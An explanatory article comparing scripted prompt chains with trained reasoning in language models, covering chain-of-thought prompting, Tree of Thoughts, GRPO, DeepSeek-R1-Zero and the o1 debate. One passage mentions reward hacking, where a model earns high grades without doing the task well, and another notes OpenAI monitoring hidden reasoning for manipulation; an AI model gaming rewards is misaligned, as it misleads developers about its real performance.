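# Scripted prompt sequences and trained reasoning in language models

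## Base models, chains of thought and the question o1 raised

A large language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Early models did badly on problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic word problems, but researchers found that large models often did better if they wrote out the steps before answering.

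There are two broad ways to get a model to work through a problem in steps. In prompt chaining, a person, or a program that a person wrote, leads the model through the problem with a series of prompts fixed in advance. Alternatively, a developer can train the model to produce and manage the steps itself. OpenAI took the training approach with o1, released in preview on 12 September 2024, and later with o3. People have argued since the week of o1's launch about how much the two approaches differ.

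### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters long in English. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

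A model's context is the text it can take into account at any moment. The context has a maximum length, the context window, which covers both the user's input and the model's output. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the window to a working memory, as opposed to the far larger body of text that the model learned from. Because the model's output stays in the context, the model can still use a subtotal it wrote a hundred tokens earlier. A model also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it does more computation on a problem when it writes out its steps than when it answers at once.

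Sampling means picking the next token according to the probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers on different tries. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. In effect, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, and 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. Temperature 0 means always taking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

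### Stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and the first, pre-training, is by far the largest. It adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them) so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous and varied collection of text. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason. A base model that receives a question may answer it or continue with more questions, since a list of questions is also a likely piece of text.

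Post-training comes last. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) uses the term for anything developers do after pre-training to refine a model and fit it to particular tasks or users' needs. This includes training on human ratings, which helps turn a base model into a polite assistant, and the training that produced o1. Irpan (2024) wrote on a machine-learning blog that o1 was widely believed to be a post-trained version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, though OpenAI had not confirmed it.

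A third stage, mid-training, now often comes between these two, and it complicates the idea of a base model. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and describes the stage as using less data than pre-training and more than post-training. The model usually still learns by predicting text, but the text is more selective. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the mixture shifts from general web pages towards code, science and written-out reasoning, while the size of each adjustment to the model shrinks almost to zero. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, list mathematics, coding and reasoning among the abilities that developers use the stage to strengthen.

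In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study from OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) started with the base version of GPT-4, which had been trained only to predict the next token. They then trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, including many problems with worked solutions, and described this as an additional pre-training step. The result was still a base model by the usual definition. So when researchers compare a base model with a reasoning model, the base model has usually been trained on step-by-step reasoning already.

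All of this computation happens before anyone asks the model a question. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer it. Letting the model write at greater length uses more test-time compute, as does having it make many attempts and choosing among them. Lightman and colleagues did the latter, generating up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and scoring them with a separately trained model. How much the extra compute helps depends on the problem. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, gave two examples in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Someone who does not know the capital of Bhutan gains nothing by thinking about it for two years. More thinking does help with a Sudoku puzzle, because a solver can go through the possibilities and easily recognise the right one.

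### The origin of chain-of-thought prompting

Writing out the steps did not always help. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found that models scored lower on competition problems when they wrote a solution before answering than when they answered immediately. Nye and colleagues had more success with intermediate computations they called scratchpads, which they used mainly on tasks involving computer programs. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, places that work before chain-of-thought prompting, the method that popularized the idea.

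That method came from Google in January 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved examples before each question, as was already common, but included the working as well as the answer in each example. They called the intermediate steps a chain of thought. Their illustration asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The model wrongly answered 27 after an example that gave only the answer. When the example also showed its arithmetic, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

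Eight such examples raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from about 18% to about 57% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more improved. Smaller models produced fluent chains that made no sense, and scored worse with the chains than without them. Scores on single-step problems improved little or not at all, as one would expect if the steps were what helped.

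Four months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They placed the words "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer and let it continue. With an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts with eight hand-written examples still did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%. The phrase did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

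The method used two prompts, so it was already a very short script. The first prompt opened the chain, and the second fed the finished chain back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". Nobody had trained the model between the low score and the high one. Kojima and colleagues concluded that large models have abilities that ordinary questioning misses and a simple prompt can bring out.

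### Two mathematics tests

Much of the later evidence comes from two sets of mathematics problems, popular largely because a computer can mark them. Hendrycks and colleagues assembled one, MATH, from high-school competitions. It has 12,500 problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, and each answer has one agreed form so that a program can check it. The best model they tried in 2021 got 6.9%. They also gave 20 of the problems to each of several university students, with an hour to work and no calculator. One student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and another, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, got 18. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, on the trend at the time, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%.

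That forecast turned out to be wrong. By the time OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), leading models did so well on MATH that OpenAI no longer considered it useful for telling them apart. Researchers still use MATH-500, a random selection of 500 of the 5,000 test problems. These were left over when Lightman and colleagues, who wanted more training problems, moved the other 4,500 into their training set. People discuss many MATH problems online, so Lightman and colleagues could not rule out that their models had memorised some.

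The other test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, a three-hour paper of 15 questions for students who did well in an earlier round. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The exam is hard even for these students, whose median score on each of the two 2024 papers was 5 out of 15. New problems appear each year, so researchers can test a model on questions written after its training data was collected. The drawback is that the two papers each year contain only 30 problems in total, so one extra correct answer raises a model's score by more than three percentage points.

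### The dispute over o1

OpenAI wrote in its post that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. It reported that o1 had learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change approach when one was not working. OpenAI hid the chains of thought from users and showed them only a summary, so outsiders had to judge o1's reasoning without seeing it directly.

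On launch day, Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested that one could think of o1 as "a specialized extension of the chain of thought prompting pattern", though he accepted that training had built the pattern in. *A Critique of Pure LLM Reason*, a Cybernetic Forests newsletter essay from soon after the launch, went much further and called o1 "next-level shadow prompting". It speculated that a separate model splits the user's request into steps and feeds them to GPT-4o one by one, which would make o1 a hidden form of prompt chaining. However, OpenAI's post describes a model trained to produce its own chain of thought and doesn't mention a separate planner.

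The people who built o1 gave the opposite account. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Ilge Akkaya called it "fundamentally different" from earlier language models. Hunter Lightman, who led the 2023 study, had spent most of two and a half years trying to make models better at mathematics, and his team had built several special-purpose systems for it. The newly trained model outscored them all. Its chains of thought also read differently. When stuck, the model would write that something was wrong and go back to look for another path. Brown recalled long discussions about how to produce this backtracking, which then appeared almost unprompted once the model could think for longer. These are first-hand reports of something outsiders could not inspect, but they come from a company describing its own product and do not replace a controlled comparison.

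ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) took a position in between. ARC Prize, which runs a contest built on abstract visual puzzles, tested the preview of o1 within a day of its release. It judged that OpenAI had applied the step-by-step idea in training as well as in answering, and described the change as a move from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning". On this view, the training made a large difference, but o1 would still struggle on problems that needed an unfamiliar kind of reasoning.

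Part of the disagreement is about the word "reasoning". GZERO Media (2024) asked whether it was just marketing-speak for better pattern-matching, and Willison disliked the term because he thought it had no robust definition for language models. Brown defined it roughly as work on problems that benefit from longer thought, and immediately added that others would define it differently. Agreeing on a definition would not explain how o1 differs from a chain of prompts. Three narrower questions are more useful, though the launch-week arguments tended to treat them as one.

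1. Who directs the steps? In the method of Kojima and colleagues, a person chose the opening words and decided when to ask for the answer, while the model supplied everything in between. A longer script leaves more of the plan to its author. If o1 settles for itself what to try next, when to turn back and when to stop, then the direction has moved from the script into the model.

2. Is the ability new? A large jump in score cannot settle this, because five words of prompting produced a jump of 61 percentage points on MultiArith with no training at all. Training might do the same job more reliably. Or it might let a model solve problems that its base model could not solve under any prompt, in any reasonable number of attempts.

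3. Do the written steps do the work? A chain of thought could carry the model to its answer, or it could be plausible text that accompanies an answer reached in some other way. Wei and colleagues made two early checks. They had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, and in another version had them write the steps after the answer. Both did about as well as giving no steps at all, so on those problems extra tokens were not enough, and the content of the steps had to come first. That was a finding about prompted models and school arithmetic, and it need not carry over to trained models and harder problems.

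Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A model might choose every one of its steps and still draw only on abilities that its base model had, in which case each side in the dispute would be partly right. Training might also give a model an ability that its base model lacked, while the chains of thought it writes remain a poor record of how it reached its answers.

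## What a scripted prompt sequence is

A script is the series of prompts, fixed in advance, that prompt chaining uses. A program outside the model sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, and applies a fixed rule to select the next prompt. A minimal script looks like this:

```
notes = problem
for step in steps:                       # the author wrote this list
    answer = model(step.prompt + notes)
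    if not passes(step, answer):         # a fixed test
        answer = model(step.prompt + notes)   # one retry
    notes = notes + answer
return answer
```

Only the function `model` involves a language model. It takes in text, returns text and keeps nothing between calls. The author supplied everything else: the list of steps, the wording of the prompts, the test and the rule that allows one retry. "Fixed in advance" applies to these rules and templates, but not to the full text of each prompt, which also includes earlier answers. A script may branch if its author specified all the branches beforehand.

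"Scaffold" is a wider term for all the software around a model, including scripts, tools such as a web browser, memory, and any procedure for selecting among answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses "scaffolding" more narrowly, for programs that structure a model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it, and puts tools and the choice among finished answers in separate categories. Benchmark makers often say "harness" instead of "scaffold".

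### From AI Chains to agents

The idea of chaining prompts came partly from crowdsourcing, where an employer divides a large job into small ones for separate workers. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) applied it to language models. One of the paper's examples rewrites blunt feedback about a colleague's presentation as a friendly and useful paragraph. The first prompt extracts the separate problems, such as too much text on the slides. The second runs once for each problem and asks for suggestions. The third combines the problems and suggestions into a paragraph. When the same model received the whole task in one prompt, its response was impersonal and left out some of the suggestions.

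Twenty people then did a writing task twice, once with a chain and once with a plain text box, using the same Google model both times. Two raters who did not know which result was which preferred the chained one in 85% and 80% of the pairs. But participants could edit the text between steps, and often did, so the study measured a person working with a chain, not the chain alone.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) has the model do part of the planning. The first prompt shows examples of problems broken into parts, and the model breaks up a new one in the same way. The program then sends the model these subproblems in order, each with the earlier answers attached. In one test, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning", it first works out "ke" for the first two words,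 then adds "g". On lists of twelve words, this method raised accuracy from 32% with an ordinary chain of thought to 74%. On SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, it raised accuracy from 16.2% to 99.7%.

Accuracy on GSM8K's word problems rose only from 60.9% to 62.4%. That version put both stages into a single prompt, so it was not a scripted sequence. Zhou and colleagues found that when a person supplied the right breakdown, the model could solve almost every problem it had missed. The lists and commands had been easy to break up, but finding the breakdown was much of the difficulty in the word problems.

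A script can also prompt a model to revise its own work. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used one prompt to get a draft, a second to get the same model's criticism of it, and a third to get a revision. The program repeated the last two for up to four rounds. For example, given code that added the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the model generated feedback that the code was slow, then replaced the loop with the formula N(N+1)/2. Across seven tasks, the method improved results by about 20 percentage points on average, though mathematics was an exception.

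The most elaborate of these early scripts, introduced in *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), ran a search. The designer chose how large a step is, how the model proposes steps, how it rates them, and which search algorithm uses the ratings. *Tree of Thoughts* tested the script on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The model rates each such position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program then keeps the best five and asks the model for the next step from each, finishing the game in three rounds.

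GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games this way, against 4% with a single chain of thought. That comparison overstates the benefit of the search, which calls the model many times per game. With 100 separate chains of thought per game, at least one was right in 49% of games, so the search still helped, but by much less. The program also supplied the backtracking, which o1's builders later reported seeing in a trained model with almost no prompting. When Yao and colleagues removed backtracking from the program, the share of correct words on small crosswords fell from 60% to 20%.

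In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, divided language model systems into workflows and agents. Workflows run models and tools through "predefined code paths", and prompt chaining is one kind of workflow. In an agent, the model directs its own process and its use of tools. Willison welcomed the post because most people who talk about agents assume that everyone shares their definition. *Workflow vs. Agent*, a post on the Hugging Face site, describes the same distinction as one between a script and a policy, where a policy is whatever selects the next action at run time. This distinction resembles the one between scripts and trained reasoning, but an agent usually acts over many calls and gets results back from its tools, while a reasoning model may do all its work in a single reply.

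### Who directs the steps

A script differs from trained reasoning in four ways. In trained reasoning, the model works through multiple steps and, as a result of training, chooses the steps, their order and when to stop. The early scripts also differ from one another on these four points.

| | Who picks the next step? | Who sets the number of steps? | Where do intermediate results stay? | Who decides to stop? |
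|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Chains | The chain's author | The author | In the program, where the user can edit them | The author |
| Least-to-most | The model lists the subproblems and the program asks them in order | The model, through its list | The program copies them into the next prompt | The program, at the end of the list |
| Self-Refine | The program alternates criticism and revision | The program, up to four rounds | The program adds all drafts and criticism to the prompt | A fixed rule, which may use a signal in the model's criticism |
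| Tree of Thoughts | A search algorithm, using the model's ratings | The designer | In a tree that the program stores | The algorithm |
| Trained reasoning | The model | The model, up to a token limit | In the model's own context | The model, up to a token limit |

Least-to-most prompting comes closest to the last row, because the model writes its own list of subproblems. But it writes the list once, before solving anything, and the program then follows it to the end. A reasoning model can change its plan at any point, whereas this script has no step for making a new plan, even if the second answer shows that the first plan was bad.

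A script can leave a failed attempt out of all later prompts, but a reasoning model's mistakes normally stay in its context. There they may cause further errors or help the model detect that something has gone wrong.

### How errors compound

The usual worry about long chains is that small errors compound. Suppose a script has six steps, each independently correct 90% of the time, and the answer is correct only if every step is. The answer will then be correct about 53% of the time (0.9^6).

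Adding a check after each step that catches half the errors and allows one retry raises each step's chance of success from 90% to 94.5%. A step succeeds if the first attempt is right (90%), or if it is wrong but the check catches the error and the retry is right (10% × 50% × 90% = 4.5%). The chance that all six steps succeed is then 0.945^6, or about 71%. In general, if p is the chance that an attempt is right and c is the share of errors the check catches, each step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)cp.

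In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning to calculate that a task can run for about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its success rate drops below s, where p is the success rate per step. At 90% per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls below half at the seventh step, and at 99% it does so at the 69th. A modest gain in reliability per step therefore allows a much longer task.

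These calculations assume that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. The calculation with the check also assumes that the check never rejects a right answer and that a retry is as reliable as a first attempt. If the check rejected one in ten right answers, the 71% would fall to 67%.

Sinha and colleagues found that reliability per step varied. They gave models a dictionary pairing words with numbers, then one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. When the researchers planted more errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models trained to think before answering did not show this effect. A script could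 avoid some of the effect by passing on only the latest total, but it would still pass on any error in that total.

Steps also differ in difficulty. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long algorithmic tasks and puzzles, found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. For a given average success rate, uneven steps make the whole chain less reliable. Five steps at 99% and one at 45% also average 90%, but all six succeed only 43% of the time.

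Errors that occur together have the opposite effect. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on linked software tasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching some data. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them singly. Multiplying that rate over a chain of 20 predicts a pass rate of about 35%, but the actual rate was 72.7%. Across all the models, on the chains without suspected flaws, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the gap to lenient grading, since a chain could pass without every intermediate result being right. They attribute the rest to correlation, because a model that copes with the early parts of a task tends to cope with the later parts. The models also chose their own steps, and successful runs typically made only 14 calls for 20 nominal subtasks. The result shows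 that multiplying success rates can mislead, but it doesn't measure the reliability of a fixed 20-step script.

The assumption about the check is probably weakest when the model checks its own answers. In the mathematics test of Madaan and colleagues, ChatGPT got about 75% of the problems right on its first attempt, and its feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. Even if all its other feedback concerned wrong answers, it would have caught at most about a quarter of its errors. If the check caught a quarter of errors, the six-step script would reach 61% instead of 71%. In the test, self-criticism raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

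Agents may also fail to act on evidence of a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to review the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often checks work.

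### Hard cases

The definition is easy to apply to a three-prompt chain. Several common techniques test its edges.

A single instruction to "think step by step" is not a script, though the two-prompt version by Kojima and colleagues just qualifies. With the single prompt, nothing outside the model reads the steps or reacts to them. The model picks the steps, sets their number, keeps them in its context and stops by itself, so this technique belongs in the last row of the table on all four points. It differs from trained reasoning in the training, which the four points don't cover.

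In best-of-N sampling, a program collects N separate attempts at the same question and submits one of them. It may select the answer that a second model rates highest, or take a majority vote, which works only if answers are short enough to match exactly. This sampling is part of the scaffold, but it is not a script either, because no attempt affects what the program asks next. Tree of Thoughts does count as a script because it makes similar selections after every step, and each selection determines the next prompt.

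Budget forcing is harder to classify. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. The trained model writes a special marker when it has finished thinking. To make it think for longer, a program replaces the marker with the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it reread the question, counted again and found three. The program can also insert the marker early to force an answer.

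This fits the definition of a script, because an outside program reads the output and adds text by a fixed rule. But the script has just one rule, which controls only when the model stops. "Wait" is a token cue, a few fixed words that change how the model continues, and the next step still comes from the model. The cue had a small effect on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, where the original model solved 8, further training raised that to 15, and adding "Wait" raised it to 17. The gains levelled off after about six uses, and too many could send the model into loops.

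Later work suggests that adding "Wait" helps little. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most or all of the apparent benefit of longer thinking under budget forcing to the lower scores of runs that the program cut short. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results, with the s1 model improving at the fourth use and getting worse at the fifth. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports a similar test on a small model that had learned to reason within a limit of about 4,000 tokens. "Wait" made the model write more but did not restore the usual gains from longer thinking.

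A product that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model has a scaffold with one scripted decision. Anthropic calls this routing and counts it as a workflow. Routing determines which model answers, but not whether that model reasons or follows a further script, and a user who sees only the product can't easily tell which it does.

The last case is a model that writes prompts for copies of itself. Anthropic describes a central model that divides up a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. It classes this as a workflow, even though the central model decides the subtasks as it goes. Under the definition used here, this is a scaffold and not a script, because nobody fixed the prompts in advance. The surrounding program only carries messages. Whether it counts as trained reasoning depends on why the model delegates. A model that learned in training when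 to hand work over would qualify, while one following a detailed instruction to split every task into five parts would be closer to a script.

### What scripts are good for

Scripts make the intermediate steps easy to inspect. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants tested steps individually and corrected bad results before they reached the next step. They rated the chain as more transparent than the text box and easier to control. Some raised the temperature for brainstorming steps and lowered it for translation, which they hadn't done with a single prompt. But chains were also more complex, and nine of the twenty participants found them harder to learn. A script can also run ordinary code between steps, so a check doesn't have to rely on the model to evaluate its own output.

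The cost of a script is predictable, though it may be high. Self-Refine with four rounds needs at most nine calls to the model, one for the draft and two for each round. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Tree of Thoughts costs about 100 times as much to run as a plain answer. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they give consistent results. It warns that agents cost more and can compound their errors.

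None of this requires any training, so anyone who can prompt a model can build a script and change it quickly. But the script's author has to write the prompts by hand, and Zhou and colleagues found that prompts for breaking up problems rarely carry over from one field to another. Their examples for word problems did not help a model break down "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so someone had to write new ones.

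## What reasoning training does, and what is known about o1 and o3

In reasoning training, the developer writes a test for the answer and the model finds steps that lead to a passing one, whereas in a script a person writes the steps. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model tries each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The method suits mathematics and code, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

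OpenAI has described the training of o1 and o3 only in outline. The clearest account of this kind of training comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published a detailed recipe for a similar model in January 2025.

### One round of training

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The "policy" here is the model itself. For a single question, a round of training has four stages:

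1. The model writes a group of separate attempts.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, r. In the simplest case, r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage, A, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group: A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
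4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero because each attempt is compared with the group's average.

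Training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when fewer attempts in its group are correct. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). In a group of eight, this is +2.65 when one attempt succeeds and +0.38 when seven do. Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability further once it has changed by a set ratio, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy.

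An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it uses the group's average reward instead. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often needs far more attempts per question, because it calculates the advantage entirely by comparing them.

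When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most with questions that are much too easy or much too hard. A model that gets a question right 1% of the time will produce at least one right answer in about 15% of groups of 16 attempts. If it is right 0.1% of the time, fewer than 2% of groups will contain a right answer. The training can therefore build only on answers the model already gets right occasionally, which matters in the later argument over whether RLVR adds ability.

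No stage of training specifies how the model should reason. The program checks only the answer, and every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a useful step or a detour. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the update makes the whole sequence more likely, including the mistake. A single group of attempts can't separate useful steps from useless ones, but over very many groups, useful steps appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, so their probability rises overall.

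### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the first open demonstration that this kind of training, applied directly to a base model, can produce a strong reasoning model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *DeepSeek-R1*, which later appeared in *Nature*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. Developers usually train a base model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, but they skipped that stage because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. Written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them.

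Guo and colleagues prompted the model to think first, between a pair of tags, and then answer. They did not specify what the thinking should contain. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a right answer and one for using the tags. For code, they checked the answer by running it against test cases. They chose not to use a second neural network to grade the reasoning because, in large-scale training, a model tends to find ways to earn a high grade without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

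Each round used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the training ran for 10,400 rounds, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the model's accuracy with a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 to about 23 of the 30 problems. A majority vote among several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

The answers also grew longer throughout the training, reaching thousands of tokens, though the reward did not take length into account. The growth was partly due to the researchers, who limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 rounds and then doubled the limit. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point.

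R1-Zero's chains of thought were awkward to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. To make DeepSeek's finished model, R1, Guo and colleagues first trained it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational thinking, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. They then trained it on about 800,000 samples and applied more reinforcement learning. The first stage lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, but the finished R1 reached 79.8%, about two points above R1-Zero. Because people influenced how R1's chains read, R1-Zero is better evidence of what the reward does by itself.

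### The "aha moment"

While solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x, an intermediate version of R1-Zero stopped partway, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and went back to the beginning. Guo and colleagues reported a sudden rise in the word "wait" during training, and took it as a sign that the model had developed a new way of reasoning without being taught to.

Two months later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. They gave it 500 problems from the MATH dataset and found a fair amount of self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. In one answer it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but they found that its answers with such reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

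Liu and colleagues also attributed some of the growth in length to a bias in the training algorithm. The version of GRPO they analysed divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.58 therefore receives a push of −0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. Because long wrong answers are penalised less per token, the model can drift towards them. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and the model reasoned about as well as before.

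*SRPO* (2025), a report on another large training run, gives evidence closer to DeepSeek's account. It counted answers containing phrases typical of reflection and found few signs of checking early in training, then gradually more self-correction and backtracking. But training could also produce this increase from a low level by amplifying a habit the model already had.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study so far, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. It examined 18 reinforcement learning runs whose base models almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

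OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of training, shows where the word "wait" can come from. The model used it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pre-training and about 4 times after mid-training on data that included written-out thinking. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to almost 13. A model can check its work without saying "wait", but Kou and colleagues found that similar phrases, such as "hold on" and "let me check", had not replaced it in the 17 runs.

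DeepSeek acknowledges in an appendix that the base model's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the model had seen a large amount of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. R1-Zero's accuracy clearly improved, but the "aha moment" is weak evidence that reinforcement learning produced self-correction, since the base model could already correct itself and may have learned to do so from text.

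### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs showing the model's AIME accuracy rising with compute, one for compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other for compute spent on answering. Both plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required several times as much compute as the one before.

On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt per problem and 83.3% when OpenAI took a majority vote among 64 attempts. It reached 93% when a separately learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000 attempts. OpenAI's table gives GPT-4o 9.3% with one attempt and 13.4% with a vote among 64. Voting raised GPT-4o's score by about four points, but it can't explain why o1 scored about 65 points higher than GPT-4o when each model had only one attempt per problem.

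OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) lists broad categories of training data, including "reasoning data", but its description of the training does not specify the algorithm, model size or amount of compute. OpenAI also did not explain how it varied the compute in the second graph.

The largest omission is the hidden chain of thought. OpenAI published only a few complete examples and gave several reasons for hiding the rest. It wanted to monitor the model's thinking for signs of manipulation, which meant not training that thinking to follow company policy, and it did not want users to see thinking that had not been trained this way. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

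### Whether o1 searches

o1 may write one long chain from beginning to end, with the model itself determining each step. Alternatively, a program outside the model may propose several next steps, score them and keep the best, which would make o1 resemble Tree of Thoughts with a better model. OpenAI's announcement fits the first description better but doesn't settle the question.

Sasha Rush, a professor who gave a widely watched lecture on the subject, listed four candidates for what OpenAI might have done:

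- **Guess and check:** The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces those with right answers. R1-Zero belongs here.
- **Process rewards:** A second model scores each step of the reasoning, so training can reward a good step in an attempt that fails later.
- **Search:** The system explores a tree of possible steps, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero explores moves in chess and Go.
- **Learning to correct:** The model trains on chains that go wrong and then recover.

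Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, first suspected that o1 combined search with process rewards. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, from September 2024, he guessed that it generated several candidates for each step, rated them and continued from the best. He gave three main reasons. The preview of o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, as much as a far larger model, though he thought it no bigger than GPT-4o. The second of OpenAI's graphs implied that the amount of compute could be set directly, which ordinary text generation does not allow. In the published chains, o1 also took back earlier steps, which he thought would be odd for an ordinary language model because such models tended to stick to their errors.

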